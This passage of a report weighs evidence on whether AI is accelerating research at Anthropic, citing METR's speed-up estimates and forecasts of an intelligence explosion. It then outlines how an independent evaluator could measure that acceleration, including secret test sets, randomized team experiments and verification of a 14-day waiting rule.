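The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 cover largely the same period, so they don't show three successive increases in pace, although the sequence might look like a regime of this kind. METR's estimate was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included unreleased models.

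Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has just made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the old pace. If it keeps repeating that amount of progress in half the time it took before, the pace becomes infinite, in theory, after one more year. If the pace instead stays at twice the old one, the same amount of progress takes another full year.

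The data so far fit both the steady case and the compounding case. Over the next six months, the pace would average about four times the old one in the compounding case and twice the old one in the steady case. METR's interval for a whole year of data runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and six months of data would probably give a wider one. A clear difference might therefore not appear until well into 2027, when the compounding case would already be close to its limit.

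In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that the productivity gains from automating AI research weren't yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching that level. METR found that people still led Anthropic's research, with AI mostly assisting them, but it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarized METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI couldn't yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

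METR saw no sign that a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Some forecasters had expected less from AI so far, including Greenblatt, who according to thezvi had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

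The combined evidence makes it fairly likely that AI is substantially speeding up research at one leading company. It is much weaker evidence that each improvement is making the next one come sooner. The data are consistent with an intelligence explosion in 2027, but also with research progressing faster than before at a steady pace.

### What an independent measurement would need

The evaluators would need to see a company's unreleased models and be free to publish enough evidence for others to check their conclusions. If the details are too sensitive to publish, a second group could review them confidentially. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary access will be enough. Besides the redactions, they note that METR planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that the check was dropped partway through.

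To measure overall progress, the evaluators could choose a set of tests in advance and keep them secret from developers. The tests would have to include open-ended research judged by people, because a score based only on checkable tasks could rise while AI remained poor at choosing what to study. The evaluators would also have to repeat the measurement at least twice, with the same tests and method, to see whether the pace was still increasing.

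Separating AI's contribution from other causes is harder. Records of staffing, data and computing power would help rule out some of them, but an experiment would be better. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams with an older one, then have judges compare the results without knowing which model each team used. This would show how much the newer model speeds up individual projects, although the effect on the whole company could be smaller if the teams normally compete for the same chips.

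Anthropic may soon create part of such an experiment. Amodei has promised that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Two weeks is too short to measure a change in overall progress, but evaluators could compare how many experiments researchers finished before and after they got the new model. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether it follows the rule, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt. An evaluator would need to be able to verify both that the company waited and that the exempt work was safety research.
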